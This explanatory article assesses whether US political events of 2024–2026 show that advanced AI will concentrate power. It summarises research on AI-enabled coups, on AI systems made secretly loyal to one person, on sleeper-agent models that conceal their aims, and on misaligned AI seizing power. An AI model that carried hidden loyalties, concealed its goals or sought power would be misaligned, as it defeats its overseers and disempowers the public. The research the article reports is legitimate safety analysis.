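# Political events of 2024 to 2026 cited as evidence that AI will concentrate power

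## What is power-concentration risk?

Power-concentration risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will give a small group of people vast, unchecked power over everyone else. The group might be a head of state and a few aides, the executives of an AI company, or officials and executives acting together. Between 2024 and 2026, many writers pointed to political events as signs that the danger was real. They cited close ties between AI companies and the US government, disputes over the structure of OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), very large computing projects, the treatment of AI as a matter of national security, and weakening limits on executive power. Whether these events are evidence of the risk depends on what exactly the danger is and how it would come about.

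### What counts as extreme

*Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile by Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, written for the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours, first describes how unequally wealth and political power are distributed today. The world's three richest men own around $1 trillion, while more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. Nearly six billion people live in places without free and fair elections. Hadshar considers all this a problem in its own right, but not the extreme case, because power still has many holders. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies. No country earns much more than a quarter of world output, and Walmart, the largest company by revenue, has revenue equal to about 0.6% of world output.

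In extreme power concentration, a small group of people holds vast, unchecked power over everyone else. Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for it in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. AI must enable an actor to acquire power, the actor must use that power to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. They define power roughly as the sociologist Max Weber did, as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours even when others resist. The extreme case differs from familiar ones mostly in its entrenchment. A billionaire who buys influence can lose it at the next election, and even brutal dictatorships have ended when the dictator died, the army defected or a foreign rival intervened.

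Researchers disagree about how small the group must be. In *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about her article, Hadshar reports that some worry mainly about one person or a handful, while others also worry about hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power. Some fear the chief executive of an AI company most, and others a head of state. A law that strengthens government control over AI companies should therefore reassure people who most fear a chief executive and alarm those who most fear a head of state.

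### Power for people or power for AI

The risk of AI takeover is related and has a longer literature. Many researchers fear that a misaligned AI system, one that does not reliably pursue the goals its makers or users want, would take power for itself once it was more capable than people. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration*, which shares a title with Hadshar's profile, reproduces a comparison of the two risks by her colleague Tom Davidson. Both scenarios begin with superhuman AI. In a takeover, a misaligned, power-seeking AI seizes power for itself, whereas in power concentration the AI seizes power for a small group that controls it.

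Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also distinguishes the two. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI*, his list of concerns has separate entries for "autonomy risks" and "misuse for seizing power".

Seizure of power by people using AI and takeover by AI itself can overlap. A would-be ruler might seize a country with AI that only pretends to obey, and then lose the country to the AI. Hadshar expects many scenarios to involve some of both, and some researchers regard the two as forms of a single risk. The distinction is still useful for political events, because a contract between an AI company and a defence ministry can be evidence of who will command AI systems but is very little evidence of whether the systems will obey.

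### Why rulers have needed other people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how states have relied on their citizens to pay taxes, serve in the military, and run the economy and the administration. Each of these gives ordinary people some leverage. Soldiers and police can refuse an order, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Officials apply the law with discretion. Even a selfish government has a reason to educate taxpayers, because they must be productive enough to be worth taxing. Following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence pushed states towards more inclusive institutions, including public schooling and wider political rights.

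Coups show this dependence most clearly. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who explains military coups by what soldiers expect each other to do. Soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so plotters seize the radio station, announce that the army is behind them, and hope that nobody contradicts them. If the bluff works, they need very few active supporters. The 80,000 Hours profile cites coups by 60 troops in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981. But the plotters still need everyone else to go along. In mature democracies, soldiers stay loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to do the same, so the bluff is unlikely to work and coups are rare.

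In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden examine what could happen if AI could do the work of the soldiers, officials and taxpayers. They consider systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. Such systems were well beyond what existed when they wrote, in April 2025. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. That many people need some persuading that the undertaking is good, or at least acceptable, while an AI workforce might need none.

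At that point people lose the power to refuse. A strike achieves nothing if AI does the strikers' jobs, and a crowd cannot hope that automated police will hesitate. The ruler could eventually replace even loyal allies with AI. Hadshar adds that such a regime might last because AI systems could keep pursuing a dictator's goals after the dictator dies, and because a regime that dominated the whole world would have no foreign enemies left to bring it down.

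Replacement need not be complete. Davidson suggests in the AXRP interview that a plotter might manage with a tenth of an automated army if the other nine tenths did nothing during a constitutional crisis. The fraction is an illustration, not an estimate. He also points out that programming military robots simply to follow the commander in chief might be entirely legal under existing US law.

It is hard to dispute that rulers have needed people's cooperation, but the claim that this need gave people their rights is harder to establish. The best support for it comes from rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income instead of taxes and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a state funded by taxes on AI profits. Yet oil states still employ human soldiers and clerks, so they provide evidence only about the link between taxation and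 accountability. The evidence about armies is thinner, and the LessWrong post acknowledges that scholars still debate how much mass conscription contributed to democracy.

### Three risk factors for an AI-enabled coup

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that uses AI in place of human supporters. Forethought's report identifies three developments that would make one more likely: AI workforces loyal to institutional leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

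Leaders have to earn and keep the loyalty of human staff, but AI staff could be trained to be loyal to one leader. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not think this would happen automatically. They expect heavy scrutiny of any system that armies or ministries deploy, and pressure to make it follow the law, but they doubt this pressure will always work. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so a demand for obedient systems looks legitimate. Correct behaviour is also hard to specify. If a system must obey both the law and the president, and its developers never settled which comes first, it may carry out an illegal order. In a war or an emergency, governments may deploy systems before settling such questions.

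A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. In one scenario from the report, the chief executive of an AI company replaces engineers with obedient AI systems and orders those systems to make the next model secretly loyal. That model builds the same loyalty into its successors. Years later, the army buys equipment that one of those successors designed or controls, and the chief executive can turn it against the state.

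Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that conceal an aim until they can act on it. But in April 2025 such deception was basic and easy to detect, and it took a lot of work to produce. Much of this scenario depends on whether concealment will improve faster than detection, which is still unknown. Detection methods will improve, but outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or may not have access to the training data.

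Exclusive access to advanced AI is dangerous even if no army ever deploys autonomous weapons. When many people have equally capable AI, they can hold each other in check. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect the number of leading developers to shrink, because costs are rising, because a company that automates its own research could get far ahead of the others, and because a government might merge the leading projects on security grounds. Access could also narrow inside each company, as safety rules keep the most dangerous capabilities from the public and most employees, and automation replaces the researchers who now need those capabilities for their jobs. A few executives or senior officials could then be the only people with superhuman AI help in political strategy, hacking or weapons design.

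This last factor is hard to interpret as evidence, because a careful company would also keep a dangerous model away from the public. Hadshar acknowledges that restricting access could sharply reduce catastrophic misuse, but that doing it badly could leave a few people with capabilities nobody else has.

The factors reinforce one another. A president with exclusive access to a brilliant AI strategist could ask it how to get obedient robots into the army. An executive with an obedient AI research staff could have it build loyalties into AI systems without any human employee noticing.

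In an executive coup, a leader who already holds office removes the limits on that office one by one, without necessarily using soldiers, human or robotic. This is the extreme form of democratic backsliding, in which elected leaders weaken democratic institutions. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but was widely considered authoritarian by 2020. AI could help such a leader watch opponents, enforce laws selectively against them, and replace civil servants who might refuse an order or leak it. But Venezuela became authoritarian without AI's help, so backsliding alone does not show that AI is involved.

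### Wealth and information

A route is a specific sequence of steps by which a small group could gain extreme power. The 80,000 Hours profile sorts the routes into AI-enabled power grabs (which include the coups above), economic forces, and epistemic interference.

AI could also concentrate power through the economy. Around half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If AI did most of that work, a similar share might go to whoever owned the AI. Governments would then draw most of their revenue from AI companies and would lose their selfish reason for keeping citizens healthy, skilled and content. They might still hold elections but make policy to suit the companies.

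Hadshar also considers whether a country or company could grow faster than the rest of the world until it owns nearly everything. She says it would have to start with more than half of world output, give up the gains from trade, and stop its technology from spreading to others. The leader in AI might also claim the resources of outer space before anyone else can get there. She calls all of these economic routes quite speculative.

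Epistemic interference is the erosion of most people's ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interests. Some of it would be deliberate, such as secrecy about what AI systems can do, or lobbying campaigns that use AI to tailor arguments to each legislator. It could also happen without anyone planning it, if events move too fast for people without the best AI to follow, or if AI advisers give advice that favours the companies that built them. Hadshar finds this route the least studied and doubts that it alone would lead to extreme concentration of power. It would mainly make the other routes harder to notice and resist.

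Together these routes could produce extreme concentration of power without a coup. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar imagines voters electing whichever candidate offers the best handouts, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. She says that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds, and that it is unclear whether they would work at AI speeds.

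Conversely, a successful power grab can fall well short of extreme concentration. No single institution, not even the most powerful government, makes all the world's important decisions today, and the path from controlling one institution to controlling the future may be long. It would be shorter for a group that controlled the US or China if that country also led in AI, which is one reason events in Washington attract so much attention.

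### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation, without any seizure of power. It may not require anyone to seek power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems serve people both because people steer them openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because the systems depend on people to function. In the US, for instance, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP and labour receives around 60% of GDP, so the economy consists largely of people producing things for other people.

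Competition would weaken human control of firms and states. Firms that kept humans in charge of decisions would lose business to firms that let AI decide, and states would face the same pressure from rival states. People also cannot count on one system, such as the state, to correct another, such as the economy. If AI displaced workers and the state supported them out of taxes on AI profits, citizens would depend on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes.

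80,000 Hours' profile treats gradual disempowerment and extreme power concentration as heavily overlapping, since a drift that disempowers most people may leave a few extraordinarily powerful. But gradual disempowerment could eventually leave no human in control, whereas extreme concentration always leaves someone in control. Evidence that people are losing influence to AI therefore does not show who, if anyone, is gaining it. The critique *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment also assume that technical progress in AI continues without interruption while people lose their influence.

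### Reasons for doubt

In the 80,000 Hours profile, Hadshar gives several reasons why power may stay distributed by default. AI may be less powerful than its developers expect, perhaps because skills such as persuasion have a low ceiling. Automating AI research may speed it up only a little, in which case no developer could hold a large lead for long. Existing institutions may redistribute the gains and prevent misuse, since voters, the press, civil society and most people who are powerful today stand to lose from extreme concentration. Fear of misaligned AI may slow its deployment and deter plotters who suspect that their own systems would turn on them. Elsewhere, she adds that strong commercial competition could give ordinary people ever better AI.

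These doubts weaken different parts of the argument. If no developer can keep a lead, exclusive access becomes much less of a worry, but the replacement of soldiers and officials with AI does not. According to the LessWrong post, automation shifts power away from workers even where several states or companies remain evenly matched. A low ceiling on AI capabilities would weaken the argument more, because every route to concentrated power requires AI that can replace people on a large scale.

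Political events bear most directly on the doubt about institutions. An institutional check is a body or rule that can stop or reverse a leader's decision, such as a court, a legislature, a regulator or a company board. Hadshar hopes people will use such checks while they still have leverage, but she worries that AI may move too quickly for them to adapt. Cases where a check held or failed are some evidence on that point, even when AI had little to do with the dispute.

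Hadshar also considers objections about how bad extreme power concentration would be, which do not affect how likely it is. A single dominant power might end the careless race to build AI, remove the danger of great-power war, or limit the spread of bioweapons. Its rulers might also be generous, though she does not find this argument particularly compelling.

### How to test an event

A political event is evidence that extreme power concentration is coming only if the event is more likely in a world heading for it than in a world that is not.

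Two terms from probability theory, the prior and the likelihood ratio, make the test precise. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before considering a piece of evidence. It can start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable cases, but a claim about unprecedented technology has no close precedents to count. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an event if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above one should raise the probability of the claim, and a ratio below one should lower it. If the event is equally probable either way, the probability of the claim should not change, even if the event is alarming.

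Company executives court presidents in almost any political future, so a friendly dinner at the White House is weak evidence by this standard. A law exempting one company's AI from every court and auditor would be much stronger evidence, because a country with healthy checks would be unlikely to pass it. The claim being tested also has to stay the same. Evidence that the rich have influence, or that a president dislikes judges, may do little to distinguish a world heading for entrenched, unchecked rule by a few from one that keeps its current inequalities and disputes. Events that don't happen also count. If a world heading for extreme concentration would probably have seen courts defied or boards captured by now, and neither has happened, the probability of that outcome should fall.

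## Which events did writers cite, and what did they say the events showed?

Most of the writers who cited political events from 2024 to 2026 were journalists, economists and critics of the technology industry who wanted to show who benefits from current AI policy. They were not trying to estimate the chance of extreme power concentration. Researchers who worry about that extreme case have said much less about current politics, so anyone who wants to use these events as evidence for it has to rely on writers who were making a smaller claim.

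### A government and an industry that need each other

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2025), a news column subtitled "The Great Fusing", describes the US government and the technology giants merging into a "codependent superstructure", in which the government needs the companies' expertise to stay ahead of China and the companies need the government's help to get energy, data, chips and minerals. The column's examples include Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre venture led by OpenAI and its partners; President Trump's tour of the Gulf with AI executives; orders to speed up nuclear power; and a House bill that would ban state laws on AI for ten years. The column also cites the roles of Elon Musk and David Sacks. Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, had worked inside the government through the cost-cutting office DOGE and was well placed to sell AI to it. Sacks, a technology investor, had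 become Trump's AI "czar".

Axios presents the merger as necessary for both sides. The neglected dangers it lists include the government relying too heavily on a few companies, job losses, threats to data privacy, and the chance that Gulf states will pass American technology to China. The column does not suggest that anyone will escape the control of elections or courts.

*AI Arms Race 2.0*, a chapter of a June 2025 report by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that the industry has invoked a race with China since the mid-2010s to fight off regulation. Its examples include a federal data-protection law and a package of antitrust bills in 2022. More recently, the same idea has brought companies direct investment, subsidies, and export controls that hold back Chinese rivals. The chapter argues that once a company's success becomes a matter of national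 security, a demand for accountability looks like an attack on the national interest, and the government can hardly let the company fail.

The institute traces much of this to Joe Biden's presidency, especially his AI order of October 2023 and his national-security memorandum of October 2024. Trump repealed the order and dropped its conditions. Meanwhile OpenAI, Meta and Google opened their AI to military or national-security work. But the chapter also reports that Nvidia and Oracle lost a huge market because of controls on chip exports, and that both were deeply unhappy about it. This fits badly with a merger, because a chip industry that controlled the government would hardly have allowed those rules.

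*Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute's full report, repeats the institute's 2023 thesis that AI is fundamentally about concentrating power in the hands of Big Tech. The thesis predates most of these events, but it is so general that almost any large deal would seem to confirm it, so it deserves less credit than a prediction made in advance usually would.

In the introduction to its interview with Sarah Myers West, AI Now's co-executive director, the outlet Hard Reset accuses the government and the biggest AI companies of brokering "exclusive procurement and land deals" to keep power among a few players. The introduction names OpenAI, Oracle and Meta as companies that want long-term ties with the administration, but it identifies no contract or site. The only specific event it cites is the removal of blog posts about AI that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and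 consumer law, had published under its former chair Lina Khan. The description of a later podcast with West, The Nation's *Down With the AI Overlords* (2026), says AI is concentrating power among "a handful of oligarchs".

In *The Big AI State*, a January 2026 policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, Brian Chen describes a very active government under Trump, though many people call Trump's technology policy deregulation. The government opens federal land to data centres, promises them financial help, promotes exports of American AI and buys shares in suppliers such as the chipmaker Intel. Chen argues that the public takes on much of the risk without a matching share of the rewards, while a few finance and technology elites gain political power.

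Chen also concedes that the sums of public money are still modest and that the administration has shown little interest in steering the companies it partly owns. Most of the harms he expects would fall on workers, communities and the environment, and all of these could happen even in a country whose courts and elections worked well.

### Weaker oversight, or an accident

In Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato argues that a few companies control the computing, data and models behind advanced AI. As banks, hospitals and public offices come to depend on those models, the companies' decisions about price, access and design begin to work like regulation. Populist leaders attack courts, regulators and international bodies for slowing them down. Large technology companies have commercial reasons to dislike the same institutions,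 so the two groups can both work against them without any agreement to do so.

Fortunato supports this with US proposals to weaken independent agencies, reduce antitrust enforcement and limit federal oversight of digital platforms. He gives no dates and names no bills. Politicians were attacking regulators long before AI mattered, and a proposal can fail, so his argument needs cases where oversight shrank and AI companies gained from it. His account of a retreating state is compatible with Chen's account of an expanding one if the government is giving up its power to restrain the companies while gaining power to help them. Chen does say that the administration is dismantling regulatory agencies.

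Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most quoted remark on the subject in February 2026, on the podcast People by WTF, in *The AI Tsunami Is Here* (2026). The host, the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath, suggested that Amodei might now be the most relevant person in the world and asked whether he was the best equipped for it. Amodei first answered that chipmakers, other AI developers, governments and civil society matter too, then said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident".

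He cited no political event. His explanation was partly the "randomness" of who ends up leading such fast-growing companies and partly the technology, whose "natural grain" he said he was working against to preserve a balance of power. The remedies he offered were government regulation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and ultimately appoint most of its board.

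*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort with the ‘overnight’ and accidental* (Angelo, 2026), a Fortune report, presented Amodei's remark alongside two events he had not mentioned: an estimated $550 billion rise in the wealth of US technology billionaires in 2025 and a $1 trillion pay package for Musk. The connection fits Amodei's wider views, because he warned in a January 2026 essay that personal fortunes in the trillions would bring outsize political influence. But the podcast itself is evidence only of how one executive sees his position.

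AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* attributes the companies' dominance to deliberate acts, such as locking in customers, bending the law, co-opting political processes and tying their futures to a national industrial strategy. Its chapter on the arms race mentions Amodei, who argued in February 2025 that the US should speed up its leadership in AI because authoritarian governments might use the technology to establish military dominance.

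Kamath also wondered whether companies simply have to appear humble. Amodei replied that people should judge companies by their actions. He pointed to his support for SB 53, a California law that makes AI companies disclose their safety tests and exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue.

### The events and who cited them

None of these writers sorts events by route, so the last column gives the nearest match to the concern each one expresses.

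| What happened | Who cited it | Route it is said to support |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 to February 2025: OpenAI, Meta and Google opened their AI to military or national-security use | AI Now Institute | AI-enabled power grabs, at most indirectly |
| October 2024: Biden issued a national-security memorandum on AI | AI Now Institute | Economic forces, through state patronage |
| January 2025: Trump repealed Biden's AI order | AI Now Institute | Economic forces, through fewer limits on companies |
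| January 2025: OpenAI and its partners launched Stargate at the White House | Axios, Chen | Economic forces |
| Early 2025: Musk worked in government through DOGE, and Sacks became Trump's AI czar | Axios; AI Now Institute (Sacks only) | Economic forces, through company influence on the state |
| April to July 2025: Trump ordered faster approval of data centres, coal projects and nuclear reactors | Chen; Axios (nuclear only) | Economic forces |
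| May 2025: The US agreed chip and data-centre deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Axios, Chen | Economic forces |
| May 2025: The House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws | Axios | Economic forces, through weaker institutional checks |
| July 2025: Trump ordered a programme to export complete American AI systems | Chen | Economic forces, through US leverage over other countries |
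| July and August 2025: The US government took stakes in the mining company MP Materials and in Intel | Chen | Economic forces |
| 2025: The wealth of US technology billionaires rose by an estimated $550 billion | Angelo | Economic forces |

Axios, Chen and Fortunato all leave out the fights over OpenAI's structure, although those were disputes about who controls a leading AI company.

Nearly all the events in the table concern money and influence. Rose Hadshar considers the economic routes to concentrated power quite speculative, so most of the events relate to the less certain part of the theory. They give very little support to Forethought's coup scenarios. None of these writers reports a military system trained to obey one leader, or an AI model with a secret loyalty to its maker. The closest evidence they cite is the companies' new willingness to work with armed forces. A coup of that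 kind would need this willingness, but ordinary defence policy would also produce it.

### Evidence and illustration

A writer uses a real event as evidence when the conclusion would be weaker if the event had not happened. The event is an illustration if it only helps readers picture a process and an invented event would work just as well.

The main scenario in the 80,000 Hours profile is explicitly fictional. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates its own research. Fear of China leads the US government to merge all American AI development under a council of officials and executives, where Apex holds three of the nine seats and supplies the AI advisers. By 2035 Apex and another company, Paradox AI, steer the council through these advisers and have no need to seize power openly. Hadshar says she has no particular real-world actors in mind. The council is much like the superstructure in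 the Axios column, but the scenario doesn't depend on the Stargate announcement.

The profile's facts about the present concern technology and markets. It cites an estimate that the Grok 4 model cost $480 million to train, as a sign that few companies can afford to compete. It also cites forecasters who put a 30% chance on a G20 country fielding a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. Its real political cases are old coups. These are evidence that a small force can sometimes take over a country, but they have no bearing on what the US government did in 2025. Tom Davidson's example of Venezuela has no bearing on that either, and Forethought's coup report is about future AI systems.

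Hadshar comes a little closer to current politics in her 80,000 Hours interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. She mentions Russia only to illustrate that a country can hold elections without having a democratic government. Asked why nobody would stop a head of state from filling the government with personally loyal AI, she suggests that democratic backsliding might already be under way, whether or not AI was driving it. This backsliding is a condition in her scenario, and she doesn't name a country where it would occur or claim that it is happening now.

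Some of her comparisons are more informative. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she uses oil states to consider whether democracies would survive if AI companies supplied most government revenue. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea, and only Norway is a healthy democracy. Other established democracies may be safe too if Norway's strong institutions protected it, but they may not be if its smaller share of oil money did, since she expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually. The comparison is evidence about how one route to concentrated power would work, though a handful of countries cannot settle which explanation is right.

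Hadshar similarly cites the Manhattan Project. When Qureshi objected that armies buy new technology slowly, she replied that the US had built the atomic bomb in four or five years because it feared the Nazis would build one first. One wartime project shows that fast adoption is possible but gives little indication of how common it is.

Commenters on *New 80k problem profile*, the Effective Altruism Forum post about the profile, also did not discuss current events, and none mentioned a contract, an executive order or a politician. They argued about whether advanced AI would remove the limits on how large an organisation can efficiently grow, and whether to ban superintelligence until someone knows how to make it safe. One thought the danger was overstated because people's selfish wants would be satisfied long before a galaxy's resources ran out.

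Hadshar says in the interview that she would not be very concerned about extreme power concentration if she knew that AI would stay at its present level forever. She would expect moderate concentration, with some very influential companies, within the historical range. Her fear is about AI that can do most or all human work, so current events might matter little to her. Turbulent politics in 2026 adds little support for that fear, just as calm politics would not have refuted it.

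These researchers may also avoid naming people out of caution. The 80,000 Hours profile warns that publicity about this risk could give ambitious people ideas or start a scramble for power, and it recommends less adversarial language. Anyone who took that advice would hesitate to name a sitting president or a chief executive, so the lack of names is poor evidence that these researchers consider the events unimportant.

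Hadshar and Davidson also disagree about which events would matter. Hadshar puts more weight on wealth and on people's ability to understand what is happening, and in the 80,000 Hours interview she expects softer methods, such as deals and influence over opinion, to cause much of the harm. If she is right, the events in the table deserve more attention than they would if the main threat were a military coup.

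### Who is capturing whom?

Writers who agree that the government and the AI companies have grown closer often disagree about which is gaining power over the other. Axios fears government dependence on a few suppliers. AI Now says the companies benefit from state patronage, but it expects the Trump administration to want them to do less work on targeted advertising and more on defence in return. In The Nerd Reich's *AI Empire and Tech's Quest for Power*, the journalist Karen Hao describes a corporate empire and a state empire "each trying to subsume the other". She calls their alliance tenuous because each wants to end up directing the other.

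The Intel purchase can be read in very different ways. The government bought 9.9% of the company and took no seats on its board. Chen considers this a missed opportunity because he would like public ownership to come with board seats, vetoes or worker representation. He also suggests studying whether to take whole sectors into public control. Critics in both parties had already called the administration's purchases socialist. Someone who mainly fears that a head of state will gain too much power would be relieved that the government took no seats and alarmed by Chen's alternative.

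Chen asks how publicly owned companies could avoid partisan influence each time the presidency changes hands, but he does not answer the question. Amodei wants elected governments to have a say over AI, which raises the same problem.

Much of the industrial policy in the table is consistent with both stories, and a country with healthy institutional checks might well have adopted it too. Chen himself calls government help with overseas business deals an unremarkable fact of global trade, and notes that Biden had also ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI infrastructure. It would be more informative to know whether a company can refuse the government's terms and stay in business, and whether the government can drop a supplier without losing something it needs.

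## How close did AI companies and the US government become?

AI companies and the US government grew closer between 2024 and 2026. The companies and their owners spent heavily on elections and lobbying, the Pentagon gave them contracts, people moved between the White House and the industry, and six companies signed a joint statement on safety with President Trump. But in the same period the companies fought each other in elections, Trump fell out with his largest donor, and some companies asked for binding laws and did not get them. These conflicts seem to count against Axios's description of a merger, which should have made it hard for the companies and the government to act against each other by 2026.

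### Elections and lobbying

Elon Musk, who ran xAI, spent about $290 million to help elect Trump and other Republicans in 2024, more than any other donor and far more than anyone else in the AI industry. But he also ran Tesla and SpaceX, which had far more at stake in Washington than xAI did, so his spending is weak evidence of what AI companies wanted.

OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and around $3 million in 2025, more than a tenfold rise in two years. It still spent far less than Meta, which spent over $24 million in 2024.

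The industry's larger effort went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes how Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, copied the cryptocurrency industry's committee, Fairshake. The method is to build a very large fund, punish candidates who favour strict rules, and give money to allies in both parties. The network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million between them, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each. One arm supports Democrats, another supports Republicans, and a nonprofit arm can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

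A rival network, Public First, wants stricter regulation and gets part of its money from Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, such committees mainly disagree about whether Congress should override state AI laws with a single national system or let the states keep their own.

The two networks took opposite sides when Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI safety law, ran for Congress. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026, although more was spent supporting him than opposing him. He later said all the spending had helped draw attention to AI as an issue.

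Both networks then spent much less on close contests. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) tracked their spending through federal records for the Intercept. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which relays his results, the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge and Leading the Future explain the retreat differently, though both explanations could be true. Sledge attributes it to public hostility towards data centres and AI. Leading the Future gave the more flattering reason that money does more in primaries, where candidates are less well known and still forming their views on AI.

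The totals below, for the whole 2026 election cycle, come from NDTV Profit and The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

| Spender | Main aim | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Republican victories | More than $445 million | $205 million went to Texas, where his Senate candidate lost |
| Fairshake | Favourable rules for cryptocurrency | $166 million | $64 million failed to defeat Sherrod Brown in Ohio |
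| Public First | Stricter AI regulation | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 candidates won |
| Leading the Future | Light federal regulation of AI | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 candidates won |

Leading the Future's record is less impressive than it looks, because many of the candidates it backed had safe seats and had said little about AI. Most of those in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which relays reporting by WIRED. The worst defeat was in South Carolina, a heavily Republican state, where the network spent more than $4 million on Senator Darline Graham. A donor who supports likely winners probably hopes they will take its calls, and such spending is weak evidence of whether it can decide an election.

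The defeats don't prove that voters turned against candidates for taking AI money. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters in 2026 were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Still, two thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, which gives candidates a reason to avoid association with the industry regardless of who pays for the advertisements.

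### Contracts and people

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for military and administrative work, each worth up to $200 million. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full amount in a single year, it would have been about 1.5% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion. No company of that size depends on such a contract, although it does establish a relationship with a customer that could buy much more later.

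By choosing four suppliers, the Pentagon also avoided depending on a single company. This mattered within months, when the Pentagon and Anthropic publicly disagreed in early 2026 over how the armed forces could use Anthropic's models.

A month before these agreements, the US Army commissioned four technology executives into its Reserve as lieutenant colonels: Shyam Sankar of the defence-software company Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research. They joined a new unit, Detachment 201, to advise part-time on technology. The commissions raise an obvious concern about conflicts of interest, since some of the executives' employers sell to the military or hope to. They lend almost no support to Forethought's scenarios of obedient automated armies, because part-time advisers do not command troops.

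More influential people took civilian posts. They included David Sacks, Trump's first AI czar, and Michael Kratsios, who became the president's science adviser after working at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Two former partners at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also joined the administration. Sriram Krishnan advised the White House on AI, and Scott Kupor took charge of the federal workforce. The firm's founders are also among the largest donors to Leading the Future, a large fund for influencing Congress.

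AI companies also hired former officials. Paul Nakasone, who had led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra, a technology official on Joe Biden's National Security Council, and in 2026 it appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board. Banks and arms manufacturers have recruited former officials for decades. A company that hires from both parties is presumably preparing to deal with whichever one governs, and it would have little need to do that if it controlled the government.

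### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Musk signed for xAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Sundar Pichai for Google. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces nearly all of the one-page text.

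It begins by making every company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Each company then commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Monitor its models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works and that any problems get fixed.
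3. Engage an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
4. Set up an independent committee of its board to oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and outside auditors, and see that problems get fixed.

The companies also agree to meet regularly to set common standards. In the final clause, they accept that "over time, it may make sense" to turn these steps into law, and commit to taking them whether or not that happens.

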